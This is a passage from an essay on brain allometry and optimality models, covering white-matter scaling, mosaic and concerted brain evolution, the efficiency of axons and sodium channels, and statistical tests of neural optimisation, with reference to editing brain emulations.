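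Mota, Dos Santos and colleagues (2019), in *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species*, conclude that white matter is not optimised to minimise wiring. They found that an equation for how much the cortex folds also predicts the ratio of grey to white matter, once it includes how cortical thickness changes with size in each group of mammals. In their view, the process that folds the cortex also makes the white matter compact, so its compactness would be a by-product of folding rather than the result of selection for shorter fibres.

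Braitenberg (2001) had already shown that a different model of wiring could fit the volume of white matter, and warned that "not every quantitative relationship lends itself to a reasonable interpretation". When several models give nearly the same exponent, measuring it more precisely may not help much to tell them apart. Testing their assumptions separately would be better, for instance by counting the long fibres that leave a square millimetre of cortex in small and large brains.

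The disagreement matters more for the pattern of connections than for the volume of white matter, because an emulation needs to reproduce only the pattern. If selection kept connections short to save space, some useful long connections may be missing, and an operator might gain by adding them. We have less reason to think useful connections are missing if the white matter is compact because of folding.

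### Connection patterns in 103 species

Puxeddu and colleagues examined the pattern of connections in brains from animals that had died naturally or by accident. They used scans to trace the likely paths of fibres from the way water diffuses along them. They divided every brain into 200 regions, built a network of the connections between them, and looked for modules, which are groups of regions with many connections to each other and fewer to the rest.

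Larger brains had more clearly separated modules. The density of connections within modules rose with brain volume, with a rank correlation of 0.47. In every species, regions close together were more likely to share a module, and this tendency was stronger in larger brains. The longest 5% of connections were also more likely to run between modules in larger brains. We would expect these patterns if distance limited connections more as brains grew, so that a large brain made most of its connections locally and used its few long ones to link modules.

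The correlations remained significant when Puxeddu and colleagues controlled for ancestry, though some became weaker. A bigger problem is that the regions are not equivalent across brains. Each brain is divided into 200 regions, so a region has a volume of about 0.4 cubic millimetres in the smallest brain and eight cubic centimetres in the largest. The regions also do not correspond between species, so these networks cannot show whether a particular part of the brain, such as the visual areas, became more modular.

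Even if large brains are more modular, saving wire may not be the only reason. Modules also allow specialised processing and can limit the effects of damage. Puxeddu and colleagues suggest that regions with related functions may have evolved close together because this saves wire, or that regions may have developed related functions because they were close together and well connected. If the second explanation is right, freeing an adult emulation from the limits imposed by distance would not remove the division of labour that distance had helped to create.

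In *How does connectivity between cortical areas depend on brain size?*, Karbowski (2003) derived a formula for the average connectivity between cortical areas and found that this connectivity changes little or not at all as brains get larger. So the need to limit wiring may affect where connections go more than how many areas each area connects with.

### Do brain parts evolve together or separately?

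Selection for better vision might enlarge only the visual parts of the brain, or it might have to enlarge almost everything. *Exploring Larval Axolotl Brain Development* (Houle, Larouche and Cloutier, 2026) calls the first possibility the mosaic model and the second the concerted model. In the concerted model, development links the sizes of the parts, so many of them may be larger than their own functions require.

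Finlay and Darlington made the best-known case for the concerted model in *Linked Regularities in the Development and Evolution of Mammalian Brains* (1995). They analysed the volumes of brain parts in 131 species of primates, bats and insectivores. A single statistical factor, closely related to overall brain size, accounted for more than 96% of the variance in the logged volumes. The olfactory parts were the main exception.

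They also proposed a mechanism. In an embryo, precursor cells divide repeatedly before they become neurons, and different parts of the brain finish producing neurons at different times, in much the same order across mammals. If the whole schedule is longer in a species, the precursor cells for the parts that finish late go through the most extra divisions, so those parts grow the most.

Suppose the precursor cells double every day, and that they stop on day 4 in one part of the brain and on day 10 in another. If evolution makes the schedule 50% longer, they stop on days 6 and 15. The first part gains two doublings and becomes four times larger, while the second gains five and becomes 32 times larger. On logarithmic axes, the later part rises 10/4 = 2.5 times as steeply as the earlier one. Real development is less regular, but the example shows that a growth schedule can produce a perfect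 power law even if no function requires it. Finlay and Darlington found that the parts that finished late enlarged most steeply. They concluded that selection for almost any ability would probably enlarge the whole brain outside the olfactory system.

In *Mosaic Evolution of Brain Structure in Mammals*, Barton and Harvey (2000) found that primates have about five times as much neocortex as insectivores, even after allowing for the size of the rest of the brain. They also found that parts with strong anatomical and functional connections had evolved together, independently of the other parts, which would not be expected if the whole brain followed a single developmental schedule.

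These findings are easier to reconcile than the argument implies, because brain size can predict most of the differences between a shrew and a human while leaving large differences between animals with brains of the same size. Suppose the base-10 logarithms of a brain part's volume have a standard deviation of 1 across species, so that a typical species is ten times above or below the average. If a line based on brain size accounts for 96% of the variance, the residuals have a standard deviation of √0.04, or 0.2, which is a factor of about 1.6. Among species with the same brain size, one that is two of these smaller standard deviations above the line would then have more than six times as much of that part as one that is two below it.

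When a part makes up most of the brain, plotting it against the whole brain comes close to plotting it against itself, so the points will lie near a line whatever the cause. Houle and colleagues avoided this by subtracting each region from the total before comparing the two, and Imam and colleagues by using the core for comparison instead of the whole brain. Barton and Harvey's fivefold difference comes from comparing one group with another. It shows that the neocortex can change separately, but one split in the evolutionary tree isn't enough to determine why it did.

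Evidence from development also supports a mixture. Houle and colleagues measured six brain regions in 77 axolotl larvae, all from one pair of parents, at four ages between 10 and 28 days after hatching. The regions mostly grew along with the whole brain, as in the concerted model. But the olfactory bulbs and the optic tectum, which processes vision, grew faster than the rest of the brain at first and at the same rate later. The larvae were already feeding themselves, so the early growth of these sensory regions could reflect a need for them, although the timing alone doesn't establish that.

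### The 2026 study of forebrain allometry

Barbara Finlay also co-wrote the study by Imam and colleagues, which concentrates on the exception to her earlier rule. After adjusting for the size of the core, they found that species with a larger olfactory system than expected tended to have a smaller neocortex than expected, with a correlation of −0.63 between the residuals. The hippocampus correlated positively with the olfactory system (0.46), as did the amygdala, the septum and the other parts of the limbic system.

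It isn't obvious why an animal with a large olfactory system should also have a large hippocampus, because the hippocampus receives information from all the senses and, in many mammals, gets rather little of it from smell.

Errors in measuring the core can't explain the negative correlation, since they would push both residuals in the same direction. Shared ancestry is a more serious concern, because the analysis used ordinary regression, which treats the 182 species as independent, but whole groups such as the primates may share a large neocortex and a small olfactory system. Imam and colleagues cite an earlier paper that corrects for this, but did not correct their own correlations.

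Imam and colleagues then looked for a functional reason in artificial neural networks. Neighbouring points in an image tend to be similar, as do neighbouring sound frequencies and neighbouring points on the skin, but neighbouring smell receptors do not. The researchers took networks that others had designed for vision, hearing, touch, smell and a kind of memory associated with the hippocampus. They arranged the networks' responses on a grid of 25 by 25 units, using a procedure that puts similar responses next to each other. On a scale of orderliness from 0 to 1, the maps scored 0.90 for vision, 0.86 for touch, 0.89 for hearing and 0.11 for smell. The memory map was also disordered.

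Imam and colleagues built local connections into their networks for vision, touch and hearing, which could have made the result circular. But when they trained networks without that design, local connections still developed for those senses and not for smell. Forcing local connections on the smell and memory networks made them perform worse. This is good evidence that the two kinds of task favour different wiring, at least in these networks. It is weaker evidence about real brains, and the researchers describe their networks as idealised tools.

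Finally, they simulated evolution. Each simulated brain had a fixed number of units and a boundary between a region with local connections and one with distributed connections. Vision, hearing and touch shared the local region equally, and smell and memory shared the distributed region. In every generation, the simulation kept the brains that did best at vision or smell, depending on the setting, and moved their boundaries at random. Selecting for smell also enlarged the memory network, although memory performance did not affect which brains survived.

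That outcome follows from the simulation's design. Smell and memory always received equal shares, so they had to grow together, and because the total was fixed, the other region had to shrink. The simulation shows that a single developmental control could produce the pattern seen in mammals, which is all that Imam and colleagues claim for it. It doesn't show that mammals have one. If they do, the armadillo's large hippocampus may be a spandrel that arose from selection for its sense of smell.

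### What tight scaling can mean

Two brain parts may change together because one growth process produces both, because each needs the other to do its job, or because both depend on a shared physical limit such as space or energy. An operator enlarging one part of an emulated brain would need to know which explanation was right. If only growth connected the parts, the operator could leave the other one as it was. If each needed the other, enlarging only one might be useless or harmful. If they competed for energy, the operator might be able to enlarge both in an emulation. All three explanations can produce the same line on a graph, and phylogenetic regression can't separate them because it only corrects for shared ancestry.

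Species that depart from the line are more informative. *Scaling laws in the mammalian neocortex* (2002) uses these species to test proposed functions and growth mechanisms. If development tied two parts together rigidly, no species would depart far from the line. If the departures also match how the animals live, selection has probably been able to change one part without the other. The armadillo is mostly active at night and finds food by smell, whereas the squirrel monkey relies on vision, and their brains differ accordingly.

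With only two species, it is easy to look at the residuals and then find a difference in way of life that seems to explain them, a habit Gould and Lewontin criticized. A fairer test would be to choose the ecological difference first, such as being active at night, and then check every branch of the evolutionary tree where it changed. If the olfactory system grew relative to the neocortex on most of the branches where animals became nocturnal, coincidence would be a poor explanation.

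Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at the same result, helps to rule out a developmental link peculiar to one group. Imam and colleagues mention that species of *Drosophila* fruit flies also show a trade-off between smell and vision. A fly's brain grows very differently from a mammal's, so a boundary in the mammalian embryo can't explain both cases. Both could reflect a shared constraint, since any small animal has limited energy for its senses, or a shared function, if animals that see well have less use for smell. Mammals may still have a developmental link, possibly one that lasted because the trade-off was useful.

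A physical explanation for a rule is more convincing if the rule also holds where selection between species cannot have produced it. In cortical folding, for example, the total surface area of the cortex multiplied by the square root of its thickness is proportional to its exposed surface area to the power 5/4. According to *Neuro-evolutionary evidence for a universal fractal primate brain shape*, this holds across mammals, between individual humans and between parts of a single brain, with nearly the same constant each time. Selection between species cannot explain why the rule holds within one person's cortex, so shared mechanics is the natural explanation. The scaling of white matter has not been tested as broadly, and the differences between rodents and primates suggest that it might not pass such a test.

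Species that fall on the same line do not necessarily grow in the same way, either. Earlier work on brain and body size had put large flightless birds on the same line as chickens, as if an ostrich's brain were a chicken's brain that had kept growing. Forcellati, Green and Watanabe (2024), in *Brain shapes of large-bodied, flightless ratites*, tested this by measuring the shape of the brain cavity in ostriches, emus, cassowaries and chickens of different ages. The large birds developed differently from the chickens, and the difference in size did not explain this, so separate growth processes had led to the same relationship between brain and body size.

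The most direct way to test whether brain regions are developmentally linked is to change one and see whether the others change too. Fong and colleagues did this in *Rapid Mosaic Brain Evolution under Artificial Selection for Relative Telencephalon Size in the Guppy* (2021) by breeding guppies for a larger or smaller telencephalon, the front part of the brain, relative to the rest. After four generations, the telencephalon had changed substantially but the other regions had not. At least in guppies, then, any developmental link between those regions is weak enough for selection to overcome quickly.

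A similar experiment could test whether the armadillo's hippocampus is a by-product. Breeders could select mice for a larger olfactory system without regard to their memory. If the hippocampus also grew within a few generations, a developmental link between the two would be the likely cause, as in the simulation by Imam and colleagues. If it stayed the same size, the armadillo's hippocampus is probably large because the animal uses it.

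## How is an optimum calculated and compared with a real brain?

An optimality model predicts what value a brain trait should have, provided that someone has decided what the trait is for. Potochnik's *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* (2008) describes this value as the one that selection would make most common if the present environment lasted long enough. Comparing species can show that two brain traits evolved together, but it doesn't predict what value either should have.

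### The steps and their assumptions

In practice the work has five steps, and each involves an assumption.

1. Choose the trait and list its possible values. This assumes that selection could act on the trait separately and that animals with the listed values could have existed.
2. State the utility function, which is the quantity that the best value maximises. This assumes that animals with more of that quantity left more descendants.
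3. State the constraints, including the price of any cost. This assumes that nothing important is missing from the list.
4. Calculate the best value. This assumes that the formulas still hold for values that no real animal has.
5. Measure the real value. This assumes that the measurement is accurate and doesn't depend on the theory it is supposed to test.

Clark and Fitzgerald (2024), in *Optimization in Visual Motion Estimation*, show how much the choice of utility function can matter, using the example of a visual system that represents the speed and direction of something moving left or right. If the utility function is the amount of information, speed matters more than direction, because direction takes only one bit and speed can take many. Direction matters more if the utility function is the accuracy of the estimated velocity. A system that registers the speed v but picks a direction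 at random is right half the time and wrong by 2v the other half, so its root-mean-square error is √2 × v. A system that always reported no motion would have a smaller error, v.

The optimum can depend as much on the constraints as on the utility function. *Investments in photoreceptors compete with investments in optics to determine eye design* models a fly's eye with a fixed total of resources for its optics and photoreceptors. Because the total is fixed, giving more to the optics leaves less for the photoreceptors, which makes the image sharper but noisier. The best eye is therefore a particular division of resources between the two.

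### A fly neuron's response curve

Photoreceptors in a fly's eye send signals to neurons called large monopolar cells. Each cell has a limited voltage range, and noise makes similar voltages hard to tell apart, so the cell has only a finite number of distinguishable responses to represent all the contrasts the fly encounters. In *A Simple Coding Procedure Enhances a Neuron's Information Capacity* (1981), Simon Laughlin calculated how the cell should divide these responses among the contrasts.

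The trait here is the curve that relates contrast to response, and the utility function is information, measured as

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is how often the cell gives response i. This is highest when every response is equally common. A cell with four distinguishable responses conveys two bits if it gives each of them a quarter of the time. It conveys only 1.36 bits if it gives one of them 70% of the time and the others 10% each.

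To use its responses equally often, the cell needs a curve that rises steeply over common contrasts and slowly over rare ones. If p(c) is the distribution of contrasts in natural scenes and the response r runs from 0 to 1, the best curve is

r(c) = ∫ p(c′) dc′, taken over all contrasts c′ below c

The response to a contrast should equal the proportion of contrasts that are lower. Laughlin measured contrasts in natural scenes, calculated the predicted response curve, and found that the responses of real fly cells followed it closely. He calculated the prediction from the scenes alone, so he couldn't have adjusted it to fit the cells.

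The calculation assumes that noise is the same at every response level and that all differences in contrast are equally worth knowing. Clark and Fitzgerald point out that this approach, known as efficient coding, measures information regardless of its use to the animal. They think this suits the early stages of vision. Those stages serve many purposes, so it seems reasonable not to favour one of them.

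The constraint in this prediction is the cell's limited number of distinguishable responses, not energy. If that number were unlimited, any rising curve would preserve all the information. An emulation could represent the cell's voltage very precisely, so it might not need this particular curve, though the neurons that receive the signal may still depend on it.

### Sodium channels in the squid axon

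The squid giant axon is a nerve fibre about half a millimetre thick. During an impulse, sodium channels in its membrane open, and the current that enters charges the next stretch of membrane until the channels there open too. More channels supply more current, which should speed up the impulse. But each channel has charged parts that move when the voltage changes, and these slow the impulse by adding to the membrane's capacitance, the charge needed to change its voltage. In *The optimum density of sodium channels in an unmyelinated nerve* (1975), Alan Hodgkin proposed that squid have evolved the channel density that makes the impulse travel fastest.

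A simplified formula shows why such a density exists. Let g be the sodium conductance per unit area, which is proportional to the number of channels. Let C₀ be the capacitance of the membrane without channels and k the capacitance that comes with each unit of g. Suppose the speed is proportional to

gᵃ/(C₀ + kg)ᵇ

with b greater than a. The speed is highest when kg = aC₀/(b − a). If b were five times a, for example, the channels at the best density would have a quarter as much capacitance as the rest of the membrane. If channels had no capacitance, k would be zero and every extra channel would make the impulse faster.

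Sangrey, Friesen and Levy tested Hodgkin's proposal in 2004 by simulating the impulse at many channel densities. According to *Metabolic Energy Cost of Action Potential Velocity* (Crotty, Sangrey and Levy, 2006), the density that gave the fastest impulse differed from the real one by a factor of two in a simple model that closely matched a real impulse's speed. In a more realistic model, where up to six charges in each channel move one after another, it differed by a factor of more than four. Squid seem to have too few channels for maximum speed. In Crotty and colleagues' simulations, raising the conductance from the measured 120 or 130 millisiemens per square centimetre to about 300 let a thinner axon conduct at the normal speed.

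Crotty and colleagues then changed the utility function. They held the speed at 21.2 metres a second and looked for the combination of channel density and thickness that used the least energy. The energy needed for the rising phase of the impulse was lowest at 170 millisiemens, much closer to the measured value. But the rising phase accounts for only about a third of the total energy, which increased with channel density and so had no minimum. Crotty and colleagues speculate that the remaining energy is unrelated to speed. If they are wrong, the match depends on leaving out most of the energy.

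It is also unclear what the model should match. Clay (2005) argued in *Axonal excitability revisited* that the standard model of the impulse needs revising even for the squid axon, and Crotty and colleagues report that his version required 180 millisiemens to fit the data. Keynes, Bezanilla and colleagues (1975) estimated several hundred channels per square micrometre, but their estimate relied on comparing how fast a poison blocked the channels with the speed in a computer model. The energy optimum is uncertain too, because increasing the channels' capacitance from 0.13 to 0.15 microfarads per square centimetre, which is within the measurement error, moves it from 170 to 130 millisiemens.

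The squid axon also has a small leak current that flows all the time. Whether the size of this leak looks like a defect or nearly perfect depends on the utility function. For both speed and energy, the best leak is the smallest possible. In Crotty and colleagues' model, each extra millisiemens of leak slowed the impulse by 1.16 metres a second. But *Optimization of the leak conductance in the squid giant axon* (2009) reports that the measured leak is very close to the value that lets the axon fire again soonest.

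### What determines an axon's thickness?

Axons in the central nervous system have diameters from about 0.1 to 10 micrometres, so the thickest have 10,000 times the cross-sectional area of the thinnest. The traditional explanation for thick axons is that they conduct impulses faster. Perge, Niven and colleagues accepted this explanation for long pathways and escape reflexes, but not for most of the brain, in *Why Do Axons Differ in Caliber?* (2012). In guinea pigs, the axons of the fornix and the pyramidal tract have almost the same range of thicknesses, although the fornix is about 5 millimetres long and the pyramidal tract is at least 23. Some axons in the cerebellum are thick even though an impulse takes only about half a millisecond to reach the end.

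Perge and colleagues proposed that an axon's thickness depends mainly on how much information it carries. Their earlier paper, *How the optic nerve allocates space, energy capacity, and information* (2009), reported that firing rates seemed to rise in proportion to thickness. In all but the thinnest axons, mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy, took up a constant fraction of the volume. Doubling an axon's thickness therefore quadruples both the space it occupies and its capacity to use energy.

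The return on that investment diminishes. Divide time into bins of length δt, each long enough for one impulse. If an axon fires R times a second, the chance of an impulse in any bin is p = Rδt, and the most information the axon could carry is

C(R) = −[p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]/δt

With bins of five milliseconds, an axon that fires ten times a second could carry 57 bits a second. Firing 20 times a second would only raise this to 94 bits. To double the information, it would have to fire about 27 times a second, which would require 2.7 times the thickness and more than seven times the volume.

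Thin axons are therefore much more efficient. Two axons that each fire five times a second could together carry 67 bits a second, in half the volume of the single axon that carries 57. By this reasoning, every tract should consist of many axons, each as thin as possible. Most axons are thin. Perge and colleagues suggest that thicker ones exist because some messages, such as signals about rapid movement, would be hard to decode if they were spread over several slow channels.

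Their survey covered 16 groups of fibres in five species, with estimated firing rates for nine kinds of axon. The rates ranged from about one impulse a second in thin axons to more than 100 in thick ones. Many of the rates came from other researchers' recordings, often made under unnatural conditions, so the proportional relationship is less certain outside the optic nerve.

The mouse experiment in *Resilience of compound action potential peaks to high‐frequency firing* supports the connection between axon thickness and firing rate. Large axons in the optic nerve withstood rapid firing better than small ones, in which sodium built up and weakened the impulses. Perge and colleagues had instead attributed the connection to the ability of thicker axons to supply more and larger synaptic terminals.

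Conduction speed may also matter more than they assumed. They dismissed differences in conduction time within the optic nerve because these are only a few milliseconds, but Bucci (2025) notes that differences of less than ten milliseconds between the eyes affect depth perception.

### Removing a constraint

To test whether a trait is a compromise, a modeller can repeat the calculation with one constraint removed and everything else unchanged. If the best value moves away from the observed value, the trait is, according to the model, a compromise with that constraint.

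For axon thickness, a simple version of Perge and colleagues' argument is to choose the firing rate that maximises

C(R) − λR²

where λ is the price of volume and energy. The cost rises with R² because thickness is proportional to the firing rate, and volume to the square of thickness. The most common axons in the optic nerve are about 0.7 micrometres thick. Suppose they fire ten times a second. This is the best rate if λ is 0.21.

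If λ is zero, the best rate is 100 impulses a second, because the axon carries the most information when it fires in half of the five-millisecond bins. The axon would then be seven micrometres thick. This prediction is much further from the observed value, so in this model the axon's thinness is a compromise between carrying information and saving volume and energy. It is a good compromise, because the thicker axon would take up a hundred times the volume and carry only 3.5 times the information.

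The value of 0.21 for λ was chosen because it gave the observed firing rate, so the match in the first half of the calculation isn't evidence for the model. The second half doesn't separate the effects of space and energy, since both requirements rise with the square of thickness and λ combines them. If energy accounts for half of λ, removing it alone would increase the best thickness to about 1.15 micrometres. If it accounts for nine tenths, the best thickness would be three micrometres. An emulation has neither constraint, but it would take more evidence to determine which one limited the trait in the brain.

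In the retina, the axons of photoreceptors conduct signals passively, without impulses, and Perge and colleagues found almost no mitochondria in them. These axons therefore use almost no energy, yet those of rods, the photoreceptors for dim light, are only about 0.4 micrometres thick. Limited space alone may be enough to keep an axon thin, although a rod has so little information to send that it might gain nothing from a thicker axon.

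A constraint can also act in the opposite direction. Sodium channels sometimes open at random, which can set off false impulses in a very thin axon. The 2009 study describes 0.7 micrometres as close to the lower limit set by this noise. If so, thinner axons would save space and energy but be too noisy, and the best axon would be thinner if only the noise were removed. But the 2012 survey includes axons in the cerebellum only 0.16 micrometres thick. These have no myelin, the fatty insulation around many axons, so the limit may differ for them.

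When removing a constraint from a model doesn't change the prediction, a second constraint may be holding the trait at the same value. If limited space and limited energy each restricted a brain region to the same size, removing either limit alone would leave the predicted size unchanged, and both would look irrelevant. The modeller would have to remove them together to see their effect.

The result is more convincing if a model with a different utility function gives the same answer. Chklovskii and Stepanyants (2002), in *Branching Law for Axons*, assumed that axons evolved to keep both delay and volume small. For an axon of diameter d, a simple form of the cost per unit length is

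α/d^ν + βd²

where α is the price of delay and β the price of volume. Conduction speed increases as d^ν, with ν equal to 1 for axons with myelin and 0.5 for those without. The cost is lowest when d^(ν+2) = να/2β. If volume costs nothing, β is zero and the best axon is infinitely thick. So this model also makes thinness a compromise with volume, although it disagrees with Perge and colleagues about what a thicker axon would be good for. It also sets no upper limit on thickness, whereas the information model stops at seven micrometres.

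Nobody knows the prices α and β, but Chklovskii and Stepanyants found a way to test the model without them. Where an axon branches, any delay before the branch affects both of the daughter axons, so the α for the parent is the sum of theirs. This gives

d₀^(ν+2) = d₁^(ν+2) + d₂^(ν+2)

for the diameters of the parent and the two daughters, and both prices have cancelled out. Two daughters one micrometre thick and without myelin should have a parent 1.32 micrometres thick, for example. Chklovskii and Stepanyants report reasonable agreement with the available measurements. That is better evidence than a match that depends on choosing λ.

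The disagreement about speed and information matters to someone editing an emulation. If thin axons sacrifice speed, the operator could shorten the delays directly. A living brain would need much more volume to do the same. A brain twice as wide needs axons twice as long, and myelinated axons would also have to be twice as thick to keep the delay the same, so each would take up eight times the volume. *Functional Trade-Offs in White Matter Axonal Scaling* (Wang, Shultz and colleagues, 2008) concluded that widening every axon like this would make the white matter of large mammals too big to support. If thin axons sacrifice information, shorter delays would gain little, and the operator would have to raise firing rates instead, which changes the signal that every receiving neuron gets.

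Calculating an optimum with a constraint removed also means applying formulas to animals unlike those that supplied the data. In *Expansion of neurofilament medium C terminus increases axonal diameter* (2012), researchers altered a protein inside axons, which made them thicker but did not make them conduct faster, possibly because their myelin had not thickened in proportion. The formula for speed describes axons in which thickness and myelin have changed together, so it doesn't predict the effect of changing only one of them.

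### Training a network on the task

For many brain circuits, researchers can't solve for the best value because there are too many possible traits and the formulas are too complicated. They can instead build an artificial network with some of the circuit's known features, train it on a task, and see whether the circuit's other features appear. In a similar study, Imam and colleagues trained networks on different senses and found that local connections developed for vision but not for smell.

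Clark and Fitzgerald describe several networks trained to detect visual motion. Researchers gave one the known connections of the mouse retina and trained it to predict the direction of moving dots. Some of its units came to resemble two types of cell in the real retina that respond to direction. In another, researchers included only the few kinds of neuron that supply the fly's motion detectors and trained the network to estimate velocity. It developed features the researchers had not built in: separate channels for light and dark, as flies have, and inputs to its motion detectors with the right signs and relative delays.

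The fly network resembled the real circuit most closely when it was trained with a lot of noise. Reducing the noise is also a constraint-removal test. If the resemblance gets worse as the noise decreases, some features of the circuit are probably ways of coping with noise. An emulation with quieter neurons might not need them, although the light would still be noisy.

When a feature appears in a trained network, the task and constraints were sufficient to produce it, but Clark and Fitzgerald warn that researchers don't know how many other combinations would also produce it. A network trained to avoid collisions might have developed the same two channels as one trained to estimate velocity. Training networks on several tasks, and removing the constraints one at a time, would show which tasks and constraints the feature depends on.

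### Adding constraints until the model fits

Gould and Lewontin complained that adaptationists replace each failed story with another, and a modeller can do the same with constraints. If the calculated optimum doesn't match the measurement, the modeller can always add another penalty or limit that brings it closer. Clark and Fitzgerald similarly argue that a circuit is almost certainly not optimal for any utility function that anyone can currently write down, but almost certainly is optimal if the definition includes every biophysical, developmental and evolutionary limit. They would rather ask which features of the circuit an optimised model explains.

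Their review gives an example of how easy it is to add explanations when a prediction fails. One theory predicted that the best way to estimate motion depends on how noisy the image is, so flies should use one method in poor conditions and another in good ones. When experimenters showed flies gratings that varied in brightness and contrast, the flies' neurons appeared to use the poor-conditions method throughout. Perhaps a circuit that can switch methods is difficult to evolve, or perhaps natural scenes are never clear enough for the second method to be worthwhile. Either explanation would reconcile the theory with the result, but the first adds a constraint and the second changes the assumed environment. The difference matters for an emulation, because if switching was merely hard to evolve, an operator might improve the circuit by adding it.

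Perge and colleagues' theory also needed this kind of help. The axons from the balance organs of the inner ear are the thickest in their survey, yet they carry signals about slow movements. They explain that each of these axons signals movement in both directions, by firing faster for one and slower for the other, so it has to fire rapidly even when the head is still. This uses a lot of energy, but they think the brain does it because it needs the signals for very fast eye movements. Their explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing that the axons were thick. They also predicted that some unmyelinated axons in the fornix would fire at rates similar to those of smell receptor axons, because the two are very similar in thickness, but nobody had tested this.

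Measuring constraints independently is the best protection against choosing them to make the model work. Potochnik describes a study of male dung flies, which wait for females at cowpats. The biologist Geoffrey Parker found that the males' waiting times followed a particular distribution. To check whether this was the best strategy, he measured how often females arrived at cowpats of different ages and how long males took to find a new one. These independent measurements confirmed that every male had the same opportunity to reproduce. Brain researchers can sometimes do the same by measuring the capacitance of a channel or the volume of an axon separately from the trait they want to explain.

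Potochnik's main reply to the critics is that optimality models don't need adaptationism to be true. In what she calls their strong use, a model represents every important influence on a trait, so selection must be the only one and the prediction must match exactly. In their weak use, a model represents only the part that selection played. Drift or development may have moved the trait away from the predicted value without making the model wrong about selection. She argues that biologists usually intend the weak use, since they spend more effort testing a model's assumptions than checking whether the trait is exactly optimal. (How close a match the strong use requires is a statistical question.)

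A model can be useful even when its predictions fail. One model of the parasitic wasp *Nasonia vitripennis* predicts that a female who lays eggs in a host that already contains a brood should produce more sons if the first brood is large. Steven Orzack found that the wasps' behavior matched this prediction poorly. He suggested that a female judges the earlier brood by a chemical signal, which may be too weak to detect if the brood is small. The model still identified a probable selection pressure, and its poor fit pointed to a possible limit in the wasp's senses.

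I find this reply a convincing defence of optimality models, but it limits what we can conclude from removing a constraint. The weak use supports a claim about direction, such as that the need to save space has made axons thinner than they would otherwise be, but not the figure of seven micrometres, because something other than selection may have influenced the thickness and might still do so if that need disappeared.

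Potochnik also warns that some constraints in a model are only place-holders for development or genetics. Her example is a kangaroo that would be better off running on two legs but is stuck at the local optimum of leaping. She thinks biologists would have little interest in a model that ignores this constraint and in which running is the optimum. Such a model could interest someone editing an emulation more, because they don't have to make the change gradually. But the place-holder shows only that evolution didn't produce running, so the modeller who removes it still has to work out what a running kangaroo would need.

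## How close to the optimum must a trait be to count as optimal?

Brain traits rarely match a calculated optimum exactly. Squid axons, for example, have at most about half the sodium channel density that would make impulses fastest. Even with a gap this large, the squid loses little speed if speed barely changes with density near the peak. To judge whether a trait is close to optimal, we need to know how much performance the animal loses, and how much it would lose with other designs.

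Młynarski, Hledík and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical analysis and optimality of neural systems*, turned this comparison into a statistical method. They treat trait values as random, but make values with higher utility more likely. If θ stands for a set of trait values and U(θ) for its utility, the probability of θ is

P(θ) = exp[βU(θ)]/Z(β)

where Z(β) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β measures how strongly the system is optimised. At β = 0 every possible value is equally likely, so utility makes no difference. As β rises, the probability gathers around the best values, and an infinite β means that the system is exactly at the optimum. This formula gives the most random distribution that has a particular average utility, so it assumes as little as possible about the traits apart from that average.

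Suppose a brain circuit could have three designs, with utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1. At β = 0 each has a probability of one third. At β = 2 the probabilities are 9%, 24% and 67%, and at β = 6 the best design has a probability of 95%.

The value of β depends on the units of utility, so Młynarski and colleagues convert it to a normalised utility:

(average U at β − average U at β = 0)/(maximum U − average U at β = 0)

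This value is 0 for a system no better than random and 1 for a system at the optimum. In the example, it is 0.58 at β = 2 and 0.95 at β = 6.

### Testing against random designs

To test whether a system is optimised at all, Młynarski and colleagues compare how well β = 0 explains the data with how well the best positive β does. The test statistic is

R = 2 log[max P(data | β)/P(data | β = 0)]

with the maximum taken over all positive β. Measurements are imprecise, so P(data | β) averages over all the trait values that might have produced the data. To find out how large R could be by chance, the researchers draw trait values at random, simulate data from them, calculate R and repeat this many times. If the real R is higher than 95% of the simulated ones, they count the system as significantly optimised. When the measurements are very precise there is a shortcut, which is to check whether the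 measured trait has a higher utility than 95% of random designs.

Suppose a researcher examines one animal and finds the best of the three designs. The probability of this design is one third at β = 0 and approaches 1 as β rises, so R is 2 log 3, or about 2.2. But a third of animals with random designs would also have the best one, so with so few alternatives, finding it in one animal is weak evidence of optimisation. If four independent animals all had the best design, the probability of this by chance would be 1 in 81. However, the animals may not be independent, because related species may have inherited the design from one ancestor. Similarly, neurons in the same brain may owe their similar traits to a single growth process.

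The result also depends on which alternatives the researcher includes. In the original example, the middle design is exactly average, so its normalised utility is 0. If the researcher adds 97 useless designs, the average utility falls to 0.015 and the middle design scores 0.49, even though the animal hasn't changed. The middle design also passes the 95% test, because only two designs in a hundred are at least as good. Młynarski and colleagues acknowledge that the range of possible values can affect the result. The operator of an emulation may be able to choose designs that no animal could grow, so a trait that scores 0.9 against the best biological design might score much lower against the best design in software.

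A system that passes the test has a higher utility than chance would explain, but selection may not have tuned it for that utility. Learning could produce the same result, and so could a growth process that selection favoured for another reason.

With enough data, even a tiny advantage over random designs becomes statistically significant, so the normalised utility is needed as well. The method can also reveal systems that are neither random nor optimised for the stated function. Młynarski and colleagues simulated neurons whose traits were tightly clustered in a region of low utility, and estimated β to be 0. Such a cluster suggests a different function or an unknown constraint. If real traits systematically lie away from the best values, β is negative and the system is "anti-optimised" for that function.

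### Monkey, rat and worm neurons

Młynarski and colleagues applied the method to 250 neurons in the primary visual cortex of macaque monkeys. Each neuron has a receptive field, the pattern of light and dark to which it responds. The proposed function was sparse coding, in which a neuron responds strongly to a few natural images and hardly at all to most of them. This may save energy and make the signals more robust to noise. The researchers generated a million random receptive fields for comparison. Of the 250 real fields, 204 were sparser than 95% of the random ones.

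The average real receptive field was at the 99.6th percentile of random receptive fields, but the normalised utility of the whole population was only 0.69. These figures are compatible because random fields are rarely very sparse, so a field can score higher than nearly all of them and still be well short of the best.

Even 0.69 doesn't describe many of the neurons. When the researchers let β differ between groups, they found 135 neurons with a normalised utility of 0.94, 95 with 0.52, and 20 with about 0. The lower groups may be subject to additional constraints or have a different function. The best population may also include some neurons that are not especially sparse on their own. Someone who tried to improve the 20 lowest-scoring neurons by making them sparser might therefore disrupt their actual function. The researchers present the analysis as a demonstration of their method, not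 as a conclusion about the visual cortex.

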